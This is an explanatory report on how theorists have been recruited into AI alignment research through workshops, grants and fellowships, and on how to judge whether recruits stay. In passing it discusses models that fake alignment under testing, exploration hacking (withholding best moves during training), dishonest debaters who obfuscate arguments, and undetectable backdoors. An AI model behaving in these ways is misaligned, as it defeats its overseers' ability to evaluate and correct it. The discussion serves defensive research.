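# How theorists have been recruited into AI alignment since 2023: workshops, grant calls, prizes and fellowships

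## Who the theorists are and what alignment researchers want from them

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Most progress so far has come from experiments, in which researchers train a model, watch how it behaves and adjust the training. Since 2023, research institutes, foundations, companies and governments have also tried to bring in theorists, who mainly produce definitions, theorems and mathematical models. They recruit mainly from complexity theory, cryptography, learning theory, mathematics and economic theory, and they want people who have not worked on alignment before.

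Much of the help alignment researchers want from theorists concerns scalable oversight, meaning methods for people or weaker systems to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Companies commonly train a model to give answers that score well with people, or with a second program that predicts people's scores. This works as long as the scorers can tell good answers from bad ones, but a long proof or a large change to a software system may score well only because it looks right.

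### Debate before a weak judge

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, whose verdict supplies the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

One of their examples is counting primes. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose the first debater, Alice, claims there are seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test them all. Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is correct, so the second debater, Bob, challenges the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.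 Bob challenges the two. She then claims one prime at 12 or 13, which is correct, and one at 14 or 15, which is false. Bob challenges the false claim, and Alice has to name a number. She names 15, the judge finds that it is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. If Alice had started with six, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, the debate takes about n rounds, while a full count has to cover all 2ⁿ numbers.

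Complexity theory can measure how much debate extends what a judge can settle. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, it can settle the problems in the class P, and by checking an answer that a machine supplies, it can settle those in NP. With two debaters, it can settle statements of the form "there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂ … with H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1". If the number of moves may also grow polynomially, these statements cover PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy, since the theorem assumes perfect play. In their one, modest experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which raised its accuracy from 59.4%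 to 88.9% when it saw six pixels in all.

### Four disciplines and a question for each

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, compiled lists of open problems by discipline to go with its grant programme, *The Alignment Project*. The lists show fairly precisely what alignment researchers hope to get from each discipline.

Complexity theorists classify problems by the time, memory or communication needed to solve them, and prove that some cannot be solved within given limits. Many of the questions in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* concern debate. A newer version, prover-estimator debate, guards against a debater who hides a falsehood among subclaims too hard for anyone to check, but it drops the counterarguments used in the 2018 version. One question is whether a protocol can have both this protection and counterarguments.

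Cryptographers study what a party with limited computing power can learn, forge or hide. This expertise is relevant to backdoors, which are modifications that make a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for some kinds of model, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided certain standard problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their construction needs a network with special algebraic structure. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* includes the question of whether further training removes backdoors, which is a separate problem from finding them.

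Learning theorists study what a system that has seen finitely many examples can reliably conclude about new ones. Their classical theorems assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old. Alignment researchers need results for cases where the sources differ. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks when a network that looks aligned on its training data stops being aligned in novel situations. The training data alone cannot settle this, because infinitely many functions fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. Some pure mathematicians work on a related subject, singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how the shape of a network's error surface affects what it learns.

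Economic theorists model parties who pursue their own ends under rules set by someone else, and they look for rules that produce good results. In a theorem published in 2015, Gabriel Carroll showed that an employer who does not know everything an employee might do gets the best guarantee from a linear contract, which pays the employee a fixed share of the output. His proof excludes actions, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the employer. Those are the actions one worries about in a capable AI system. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks what the best arrangement is when such actions are possible, given that a rule that lowers the chance of harm may also make the system less useful.

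### The case for recruiting them

Scott Aaronson is a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years on leave at OpenAI. In an October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he described recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. He said the fear is that ideas that only work empirically will stop working when applied to a superintelligence.

A test shows only how a model behaved on the inputs someone tried. Aaronson pointed out that any model a reputable company releases will have professed good intentions in testing, but so would a model that recognised the test and was biding its time. Good results today are therefore less conclusive than one would like. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned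 but was still very worried about later ones. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group in Berkeley. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) on the basis of a precedent from cryptography. Designers of early encryption schemes patched whatever attackers had broken. Researchers then defined "secure" and built schemes that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions, and those schemes have withstood decades of attack. RESI's founders argue that testing finds failures but cannot establish that an important class of failures is absent.

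The precedent from cryptography is good, though narrower than it sounds. The security of the RSA cipher still depends on nobody knowing a fast way to factor large numbers, and no theorem about a cipher stops an employee from leaking the key. Cryptographers gained a written assumption that others could attack. Something similar has already happened in alignment. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proved that under their protocol a debater with a correct argument can always win if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. Safety does not depend on that condition, because an honest opponent can win on average against a false argument whether or not it is stable. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, and the main theorem failed.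 Three theorists at Berkeley and Austin, now co-authors, found and repaired the error, and it is hard to imagine anyone correcting a rule of thumb so precisely.

### The case against

Theorems need precise statements, and nobody has a precise statement of what people intend. The prime-counting debate works because "prime" has a definition that the judge can check. OpenAI hired Aaronson in 2022 partly to find out whether results on interactive proofs could show how a weak verifier might make a powerful machine tell the truth. Those results all require the disputed claim to be stated mathematically. Aaronson asked whether stating mathematically that an AI will be nice and do what its users want isn't something like 90% of the problem. After a few years in the field, Aaronson, who is recruiting students to it, had no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute, only a collection of separate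 problems where theory had helped or might help.

The founders of RESI would reply that cryptographers routinely turn murky concepts into definitions. They may be right, but "secure" was much less murky than "does what we mean". The alignment team at UK AISI is more cautious and concentrates on a less ambitious goal, honesty, which is easier to state and in some cases to verify. That work is also unfinished, since the existing debate theorems concern whether answers are correct, and the team lists a formal definition of honesty as an open problem.

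A different complaint is that the theorems may not describe real models. Many are asymptotic, meaning they guarantee some property if a process gets enough good data, training time and network capacity, but leave open whether any actual training run has enough. A proof about debate typically describes an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater gains by changing strategy. Learning theory can show that training gets close to such a state when the problem is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms), but training a neural network is not a convex problem. The theorems also usually allow failure in a small fraction ε of cases. The standard theory treats those failures as randomly scattered, but a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose where they fall. These criticisms come from UK AISI, which favours the approach. Vincent Conitzer, a theorist at Carnegie Mellon University,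 raised the general worry in his slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, asking whether researchers go back and forth between abstract superintelligence and today's language models a bit too easily.

Some people doubt that any of this will be enough. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records an August 2026 debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, told Geoffrey Irving that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence. Irving strongly disagreed. Yudkowsky's claim applies to experimenters as much as to theorists.

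By 2026 recruiters also had to ask whether AI systems could do the theorists' work. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) described how Resolution, the safety company where Irving is now chief scientist, used AI agents to write a computer-checkable proof of the resolution of singularities, a deep theorem behind singular learning theory. A researcher and the agents drew up a 112-page plan from the existing literature. The agents carried it out in about a week, writing about 600,000 lines of code at an estimated cost of $135,000. In experimental work, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train away ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the best of the agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*).

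In both cases, people had chosen the target beforehand. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks and set scalable oversight apart as hard to supervise. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, similarly distinguishes running experiments toward a given aim from working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. So proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce, and a theorist's value to alignment increasingly lies in definitions and in choosing what to prove. That advantage may not last either, because RESI also intends to use AI agents to stress-test definitions.

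### How theorems are meant to combine with experiments

UK AISI set out its answer in May 2025, in the alignment team's research agenda. The team regards experiments on current models as probably too weak a basis for safety and full formal verification as probably too hard. It therefore starts from a safety case sketch, an outline of the argument a developer would have to make that a system is safe, with the gaps left showing. For a system trained by debate the developer must defend four claims:

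1. Training has in fact taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. The game, if the system plays it well, rewards correct answers.
3. The system will behave in much the same way after release.
4. Being correct most of the time is safe enough for the intended use.

A theorem about a debate protocol supports the second claim but does little to support the others. The first claim needs some reason to believe that training reaches an equilibrium, and in particular that the model is not exploration hacking, which means withholding its best moves so that training never reinforces them. The team proposes to train models to exploration hack deliberately and then test which countermeasures work. For the third claim, it relies on continued training after release. The fourth claim depends on the stakes, because mathematics cannot make occasional errors acceptable where a single error would be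 a disaster.

Theorists and experimenters give each other problems to work on. Experiments with debate revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but cannot find it. Theorists working on that problem arrived at the stability condition. Experiments now need to test whether real arguments are stable, and the team suggests making small changes to the outputs of people and models and measuring how much the verdicts change. The team thinks existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment, since most of these problems do not depend on one another and a newcomer can understand them without knowing the whole safety case.

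### What governs a theorist's choice of topic

Even if there is room for ten times as many theorists, they may not come, because an academic theorist's career depends on the opinion of others in the same subfield. Doctoral students spend years learning its techniques and usually take their first problems from an adviser who works in it. In the United States, an assistant professor typically comes up for tenure after about six years, and the university then asks senior people in the field for letters. Complexity theorists and cryptographers publish mainly at a few selective conferences, such as STOC, FOCS and CRYPTO, and economists in a few journals where a paper can take years to appear. Reviewers there reward depth and new techniques, and give little credit for usefulness to AI safety alone. An untenured theorist who turns to alignment therefore risks spending several years on papers that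 the letter-writers may not know how to value. The move was less risky for Aaronson, who had already worked on quantum computing for some 25 years.

Some organisers are trying to change these conditions. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, pays its reviewers and has Aaronson, Conitzer and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman on its advisory board. Its submissions include theorems, one of which gives an exact condition under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions, even if each reviewer may be misaligned. Hiring committees may still give more weight to venues they have known for decades. RESI wants its members to share ideas early instead of racing to publish. It also promises to support the credit and careers of junior researchers, which suggests that its founders see the danger to them.

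It matters at least as much to have a supply of clean problems, which specialists can attack in the language of their own field without first forming a view on superintelligence. Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture is a good example. Take a neural network that turns 2n bits into n numbers. If its weights are random, each number is negative about half the time, so all n are negative on a given input with probability around 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are 2²ⁿ inputs, one expects about 2ⁿ of them to give all negatives. It would be a striking coincidence if none did. Christiano conjectures that there is always a reason for such a coincidence, in the sense that some short certificate lets a fast algorithm tell the network from a random one, with perhaps 1% error. Aaronson is sceptical, but likes that the question has an answer and that either answer would bear on how much one can learn about a model from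 its weights.

Such clean problems are scarce and take skill to formulate. Christiano first posed this one for random circuits because random neural networks were hard to work with. Aaronson's group in Austin advertises for problems as well as students. Clean problems also have a drawback. UK AISI observes that researchers who cannot tell which problems are critical tend to choose the theoretically appealing ones. A theorist can solve one of these and then go straight back to complexity theory.

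Recruiters appeal to these incentives in four main ways. A workshop is a meeting of a day or two to several weeks where alignment researchers present their problems to theorists and the two groups can start work together. A call for proposals is a funder's public invitation to apply for grants on specified topics. A prize is money a sponsor promises in advance for solving a stated problem or for the best entry on it. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research position, usually with a mentor.

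## How to tell sustained research from a single paper

One alignment paper is weak evidence that a scheme has recruited a theorist. The author may have written it for the grant, or after a month at a workshop, and then gone back to complexity theory. Sustained research is better evidence. It means further alignment work by an outside researcher after the scheme's money or event has ended. The persistence rate is the share of a scheme's outside researchers who do such work within a stated period. Organisers need to settle the details of this measure beforehand, because they could get almost any rate by choosing them afterwards.

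### Whom to count, what to count and when

An outside researcher is someone who had not worked on alignment before the scheme and did not work for its organiser. The best cut-off is the day the organiser announced the scheme, since people may write a first alignment paper to apply. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes some of the first grants from the Alignment Project. One went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which mainly works on designing safe AI, so that grant recruited no outsiders. Another went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues. They may well count as outsiders, but an evaluator would have to check their earlier papers to be sure.

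The programme's call supplies a usable definition of alignment work. UK AISI asked for ways to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and for ways to design systems that don't attempt them. Partial progress on either question also counts, such as a better debate protocol. A paper can qualify without mentioning AI. A proof of Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture would count even if its author cared only about circuits, because an alignment researcher posed the question and others could use the answer. Adding an opening paragraph about superintelligence to an ordinary learning theory paper does not make it alignment work. An evaluator can ask whether anyone in alignment would still have a use for the theorem if that paragraph were removed.

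A reasonable time for the check is 24 months after the money or event ends. The evaluator leaves out any paper that the scheme paid for or that began at its event, since those can keep appearing long afterwards, and accepts preprints, since economics journals are slow. An earlier check is risky because a change of direction may not last. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant holders and found that those working on funders' topics changed direction more than the others, but both groups tended to drift back once the funding expired.

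For students and young fellows, 24 months is probably too short. *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025* reports that researchers in American neurosurgery departments who started on a training award and later won an independent one took a median of five years to do so. A second check at five years would catch many of the late starters.

For a prize, the evaluator measures time from the day of the award. Funding for a permanent post has no end date to measure from, so the evaluator can only look for people elsewhere who have taken up the work.

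### Papers, jobs, students and citations

A second paper is the easiest thing to look for, but looking for one encourages theorists to relabel existing work in the terms of the call. A researcher quoted in the Good Science Project's *Three thoughts on "high-risk" research* expected that asking applicants to sound transformative would produce "self-bragging and a soup of fashionable terms". The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* looked for real changes of direction among Norwegian and Swiss grant holders. It reports that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the same people's whole output shifted much less, and about as much as under grants with no set topic. Some of them may have relabelled old work, and others may have added a side project. In both cases, the share of a person's output that concerns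 alignment is more informative than a second paper.

It can be hard to tell relabelling from a good new use of an old idea. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have an Alignment Project grant to test an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. Silverstein had already developed it with G. Bruno De Luca. The hope is that its more predictable results will let people steer training towards aligned solutions. A later paper from the project would count as alignment work if it demonstrated such steering, but not if it showed only that the optimiser converges faster.

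A change of job is harder to fake, because the person has to give something up. But tenured professors can change their subject without changing their employer, so a count of job changes would miss Aaronson, who still works at Austin. It would also include a theorist whom an AI company hires and then assigns to making models more capable. A theorist hired by the funder still depends on the funder's money.

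Training students in alignment suggests that a professor expects to stay with the subject for years, but students do not always finish. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional papers. The effect may be smaller for a computer science student who works on debate, since that is a smaller change of field. Double counting is a worse problem. Students usually take their adviser's topic, so a professor with four students on alignment may represent one decision rather than five. It is safer to count students only if they still work on alignment after leaving the group.

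Citations by people with no ties to the funder are the best sign that others continued the research. But they accumulate slowly, and few people who might cite a theorem about debate are clearly independent of a funder like the Alignment Project, which has 60 funded teams and whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Counting only outside citations can also miss the most useful readers. The three theorists who repaired the main theorem on prover-estimator debate were added to the paper as co-authors, so if they cite it now, a database will record a self-citation.

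The least bad test of sustained research is therefore whether the theorist has produced a new piece of alignment work that someone independent of the funder has read. Jobs, students and citations can then strengthen or weaken the case. Reading the work matters more as AI agents make proofs easier to produce, because a theorist can now publish another paper without thinking much about the question.

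### Who would have come anyway

Even an accurate persistence rate can overstate a scheme's effect because of selection bias. People choose whether to apply, and those who do may already have been moving into the field. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics even slightly, and the American Economic Association notes in its summary that they respond far more to calls close to their existing work. Asking applicants about their plans does not help much. AISI, for example, wants Challenge Fund proposals for research that would not otherwise happen, so applicants are unlikely to admit that theirs would happen without the grant.

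Evaluators of science funding usually compare funded applicants with rejected ones. If a funder ranks proposals and funds those above a cutoff, applicants just above and just below it should be similar, so later differences between them mostly reflect the award. Even a cruder comparison with all rejected applicants can show that a scheme's effect is smaller than its participants' success rate suggests. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* followed young medical researchers who had applied for a training scheme. Of those accepted, 72% later won funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), compared with 58% of those rejected. Some of that 14-percentage-point difference may exist only because the selectors picked stronger candidates.

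Both figures also leave out applicants who had left that kind of research, and a persistence rate has to include them. The choice of denominator can change the rate a good deal. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* tracked 1,496 first-time grant holders and found that 57% later won another grant, compared with 65% of those who applied again.

People who leave research also complicate the near-miss comparison. *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* compared junior scientists who fell just above and just below the NIH funding line. Those who just missed had more than a 10% chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system, yet in the longer run near-miss applicants outperformed narrow winners. Rejection may have spurred them on, but if it mostly drove out weaker applicants, those who remained would look better on average even if nobody had improved. An alignment funder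 should track everyone on both sides of the line, including those who leave research.

Another difficulty is that applying for a grant can itself change what scientists do. *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part* found that scientists who entered a Swiss grant competition published more and widened their networks whether or not they won. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared winners and rejected applicants with similar scientists who had not applied, measuring how closely each person's research matched the topic of a Swedish funder's call before and after it. Winners and rejected applicants moved towards the topic at a similar rate, and more than the non-applicants did.

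This result could mean that writing a proposal drew people into the topic. In that case, the call recruited even those it rejected, and a near-miss comparison would wrongly put its effect at zero. The result could also mean that the applicants were already moving into the topic and the call recruited hardly anyone. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have distinguished between these explanations.

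The Alignment Project could run a comparison of this kind. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, which leaves 41 teams that came close. UK AISI's staff helped all the shortlisted applicants sharpen their plans, so these teams are not an untouched control group. The 700 or so applicants rejected earlier had less contact with the staff but were presumably less like the winners.

Workshops often have no ranked list of rejected applicants, but their organisers can at least compare participants with the rate at which scientists change topics anyway. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that this rate is rising. In *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, Brady, Traag and colleagues use the change that follows grants without a set topic as their baseline. For alignment, the baseline would be the share of similar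 theorists who took up the subject without attending any such event.

### What a persisting researcher costs: an invented example

Dividing a scheme's cost by the number of outside researchers who persist gives a figure that funders can compare. The following numbers are invented. A call spends £27m on 60 teams, of which 24 already worked on alignment. Of the 36 new teams, 30% persist, or about 11, at a cost of roughly £2.5m each. A fellowship costs £0.8m and takes 20 newcomers. Five of them persist, at £160,000 each. (The real Alignment Project also has £27m and 60 teams, but its £27m is the total for the fund, which has a second round to come.)

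The fellowship looks about 15 times cheaper on these figures partly because they include what the call spent on research by 24 established teams. That money was not wasted. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) even suggests that scientists may do less influential work when funding draws them away from their familiar areas. If all the teams received equal grants, the newcomers' share of the budget was £16.2m, or £1.5m for each newcomer team that persisted.

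Suppose that 10% of the new teams and 20% of the fellows would have taken up alignment and stayed with it anyway. The fellows' share is higher because many of them had decided on the field before they applied. The call then added 7.2 teams (20% of 36) at £2.25m each, and the fellowship added one person (5% of 20) for £800,000.

A team and a fellow are not equivalent either. A professor's team may train students for decades, while a fellow may still need to find a first permanent job. If one persisting team counts as five persisting fellows, the call's figure falls to the equivalent of £450,000 per fellow and the ranking reverses.

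| Cost per persisting recruit (invented figures) | Call | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | £2.5m per team | £160,000 per fellow |
| Newcomers' share of the budget only | £1.5m per team | £160,000 per fellow |
| Also leaving out those who would have come anyway | £2.25m per team | £800,000 per fellow |
| Also counting one team as five fellows | £450,000 per fellow-equivalent | £800,000 per fellow |

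The last row depends heavily on guesses. With the other assumptions unchanged, the call does better once a team is worth about three fellows. If the two "anyway" rates are swapped, the fellowship does better again, at about £270,000 against £900,000 for the call. Seniority also affects the persistence rate. In the neurosurgery data, 40.4% of those who started on a mentored career award later won independent funding, against 8.0% of those who started on a fellowship, but the two awards serve people at different career stages. A scheme for senior people can therefore show a higher rate without being better designed.

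Small cohorts add to the uncertainty. If five of 20 fellows persist, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 49%, or from about £460,000 down to £80,000 per fellow who persists. No evaluation of 20 people could reliably detect a net gain of one. Small fellowships need to pool results from several cohorts before anyone ranks them.

### Why it is too early to judge the 2026 grants

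The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first Alignment Project awards to 20 February 2026. A one-year grant from that round would be due for its 24-month check in early 2029, or in February 2028 if the 24 months were counted from the day of the award. In December 2026, an evaluator can count the newcomers among the grant holders and read what they have published so far. Those papers come from the grant itself, so the persistence rate is still unknown rather than zero.

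Only schemes whose funding or event ended by December 2024 have had their full 24 months. Organisers of newer schemes can still make a later check possible by recording what everyone had published before the scheme began, and by keeping the names and scores of rejected applicants, with permission to contact them. Rejected applicants are the best comparison group, and their publication records can still be checked in 2029 if the funder has kept the list.

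## Workshops at theory institutes and theory conferences

Alignment researchers have been presenting their problems at theorists' workshops since 2023, so some of these events are old enough for a 24-month check. But organisers rarely publish attendee lists, so outsiders usually know only who spoke, whereas a funder can look up everyone it funded.

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, in Berkeley, has held the best-known series of workshops. It hosts visiting theorists for programmes of about a semester, each of which includes week-long workshops. A visitor who came to study language models, with no interest in alignment, might hear Paul Christiano explain a problem, question him after the talk and then have two months to work on it with a colleague at the institute. The visitor can do this without writing a grant proposal or telling a tenure committee about a change of subject.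 The institute also streams and records its talks. The recordings reach people who would never make the trip, but it is hard to find out who was recruited through them.

### What the organiser has to decide

*A Workshop that Works* (Yunes and Key, 2014) distinguishes a conference, where experts from a wide range of areas present new results, from a workshop, where fewer people come to collaborate. Many events called workshops are actually small conferences, and whether an event recruits anyone depends on how the organiser schedules the time.

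Established alignment researchers know which problems matter, but if they give all the talks, they can end up talking mostly to each other. Outside theorists have a better idea of which problems their field could attack, but they may just present their latest paper with a new introduction. A one-hour talk gives the speaker time to define a problem exactly, but it takes up an hour that people could have spent working on one. Theorists are used to open problem sessions, where each speaker takes a few minutes to state a question they can't answer. Such a session is a quick way to share the well-defined problems that alignment lacks.

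Follow-up funding lets people who meet at a workshop keep working together after it ends. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, offers this at its Berlin event. According to the institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop*, participants can apply for its grants for projects they start there, attendees vote on a $10,000 prize for the best project, and participants may stay on at the office for a few weeks.

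### Berkeley in 2023 and 2024

The Simons Institute's first large workshop on language models ran from 14 to 18 August 2023. Nuit Blanche (2023), a blog on applied mathematics and machine learning, reproduced the programme, which had 24 full-length talks. Most were about what the models could do and why they worked. Three addressed safety directly. Nicholas Carlini asked whether aligned models stay aligned when attacked with carefully chosen inputs, Christiano spoke on formalising explanations of what a neural network does, and Scott Aaronson spoke on watermarking. Shafi Goldwasser moderated a panel.

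A workshop on language models was probably a better way to recruit theorists than a week on alignment would have been. In the summer of 2023 theorists already wanted to understand language models, and many of those who heard Christiano speak would not have travelled across the country just to hear him.

In October 2024 the institute held a workshop with alignment in its title, *Alignment, Trust, Watermarking, and Copyright Issues in LLMs*. The wide-ranging talks included one by Yangsibo Huang of Google on how to measure copyright risk and compensate copyright owners, described in Class Central's *Open Technical Questions in Generative AI Copyright and Risk Mitigation*. Of the workshop's topics, watermarking was the one that had become popular among theorists.

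### Why watermarking drew theorists

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that lets someone with a secret key recognise a model's output. At each step, a language model normally picks the next word at random, choosing each possible word i with probability pᵢ. Aaronson devised a scheme at OpenAI in 2022 that instead uses a pseudorandom function of the key and the last few words to assign each candidate a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The model then outputs the word with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ). Each word still comes up with probability pᵢ, so the text is as good as before.

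Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and will find that those of the chosen words are unusually high. Suppose there are always two equally likely next words. The scheme picks the one with the larger number, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 in text written without the scheme. Over 200 words, that gap is about eight standard deviations. If only one next word is possible, the scheme can't embed a signal.

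Cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir had already defined a watermark as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can detect it without the key. At the October 2024 workshop, Noah Golowich of MIT presented joint work with Ankur Moitra on an undetectable scheme that survives insertions, deletions and substitutions. According to Class Central's *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks*, it needs weaker assumptions than earlier schemes. Rohith Kuditipudi of Stanford described another scheme, which works even after someone has edited a constant fraction of the text (Class Central's *Distortion-Free Mechanisms for Language Model Provenance*). By 2025 watermarking had its own workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with Aaronson as an invited speaker (ICLR's *Scott Aaronson*).

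Little of this is alignment work by the definition in UK AISI's call. A watermark doesn't stop an AI system from carrying out a dangerous action, or make it less likely to attempt one. Colleagues in alignment have made this complaint to Aaronson, who answers that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether one can stamp an AI so that its outputs always remain recognisable. Such a stamp would help people trace a system that had escaped their control, but a theorem about watermarked essays falls some way short of providing one.

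A better argument for watermarking is that some of its theorists went on to study backdoors. Gunn and Christ, with Neekon Vafa, found technical problems in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors. In October 2025 Vafa presented a new construction, joint with Andrej Bogdanov and Alon Rosen, to the ML and cryptography reading group that Goldwasser, Yael Kalai, Jonathan Shafer and Vinod Vaikuntanathan organise. The construction hides a backdoor even from someone who can read all of a model's weights. Backdoors are on UK AISI's list of problems, so watermarking may have been a step towards alignment work for Gunn and Christ.

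The Simons workshops did little to spread the topic. Christ, Gunn and Zamir had posted their paper by June 2023, two months before Aaronson spoke in Berkeley. The topic spread because it was a well-posed problem in cryptography, and the workshops gave people already working on it somewhere to meet.

### Who spoke in April 2025

*Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, held from 14 to 18 April 2025, was the first workshop in the series devoted entirely to safety. The Simons Institute ran it with IVADO, a Montreal AI consortium, as part of a semester on language models. IVADO lists Yoshua Bengio, Siva Reddy, Sasha Rush and Umesh Vazirani as the organisers. Each of the 23 speakers had an hour.

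The table sorts them by what they were known for before that week. An established safety researcher is someone who already had AI safety as a main subject or a job.

| Group | Speakers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Established safety researchers | Barak, Bengio, Cohen, Dalrymple, Grosse, Hendrycks, Hilton, Irving, Lowe, Murfet, Perez, Piliouras, Steinhardt | 13 |
| Machine-learning researchers | Courville, Gidel, Kolter, Malkin, Pal, Raghunathan, Reddy, Song, Sridhar | 9 |
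| Theorists from outside | Goldwasser | 1 |

Several of these people could be classified differently. Zico Kolter, Aditi Raghunathan and Dawn Song had all worked on attacks or robustness, and moving them to the first group would bring it to 16. Georgios Piliouras, a game theorist at a Singapore university, might count as an outsider, but he had already published a paper on debate with Geoffrey Irving in 2023. Goldwasser's classification is also doubtful, because she had published on backdoors three years earlier and had become director of the Simons Institute in 2018. Under the strict definition of an outside researcher, the programme had no outside theorists.

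The organisers had therefore chosen speakers who already worked on AI safety. That was reasonable if the audience did not, since somebody has to present the problems. Boaz Barak, Daniel Murfet and Piliouras may have been the best recruiters there. All three were known for their work in theory or pure mathematics before they took up safety, and a complexity theorist might find their example more persuasive than a talk by someone who had always worked on AI.

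Little is known about who was in the audience. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) reports that the consortium sponsored 32 professors and students from across Canada, but doesn't give their fields. All six speakers with an IVADO affiliation were machine-learning researchers, so the sponsored group probably were mostly machine-learning researchers too. Any theorists in the audience would mostly have been residents of the institute or researchers based nearby.

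The timetable had 23 hours of talks, a one-hour panel, and nearly 15 hours for lunches, breaks and a reception. It had no open problem session or working groups, and lunch was "on your own". Because people left to themselves at lunch tend to sit with people they know, a newcomer with no friends in alignment could have attended all week without meeting anyone.

In April 2024, FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, brought together scientists in Berkeley who had independently arrived at similar ideas about quantitative safety guarantees. The meeting led to a position paper, according to FAR.AI's *Past Events*. FAR.AI's first alignment workshop, in February 2023, was a more conventional recruiting event with 80 leading machine-learning researchers, but few of its events since then have been aimed at theorists.

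### Whether meetings produce collaborations

The best evidence comes from Scialog, a series of three-day meetings run by an American funder, the Research Corporation for Science Advancement. Each meeting brings together about 50 early-career scientists. The organisers assign everyone to discussions of around ten people and to half-hour sessions of three or four. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and write proposals, and the corporation funds some of the proposals.

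*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied four of these meetings, with 254 participants and 4,897 possible pairs. Pairs who wrote a proposal together had spent 63% more effective time together than pairs who didn't. Effective time counts an hour in a small group for more than an hour in a large one. This difference could have arisen because the organisers grouped people who were likely to get on. For one meeting, the researchers therefore compared the real timetable with 2,500 alternatives that the scheduling software had produced and that scored about as well. If contact made no difference, the eventual collaborators should have had about as much time together under the alternatives. The real timetable gave them more time together than over 99% of the alternatives did.

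Among pairs who had not known each other, the odds of a joint proposal were 0.15 if they had shared a small session and 0.017 if they hadn't but could have under another timetable, a factor of 8.7. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) found a similar pattern in groups of three, comparing 52 trios who wrote a proposal together with 113,908 possible trios who did not. Half an hour in a group of just those three was associated with 22 times higher odds of a proposal, while the equivalent amount of contact between only two of them was associated with 2.4 times higher odds. This second analysis is correlational and doesn't compare alternative timetables.

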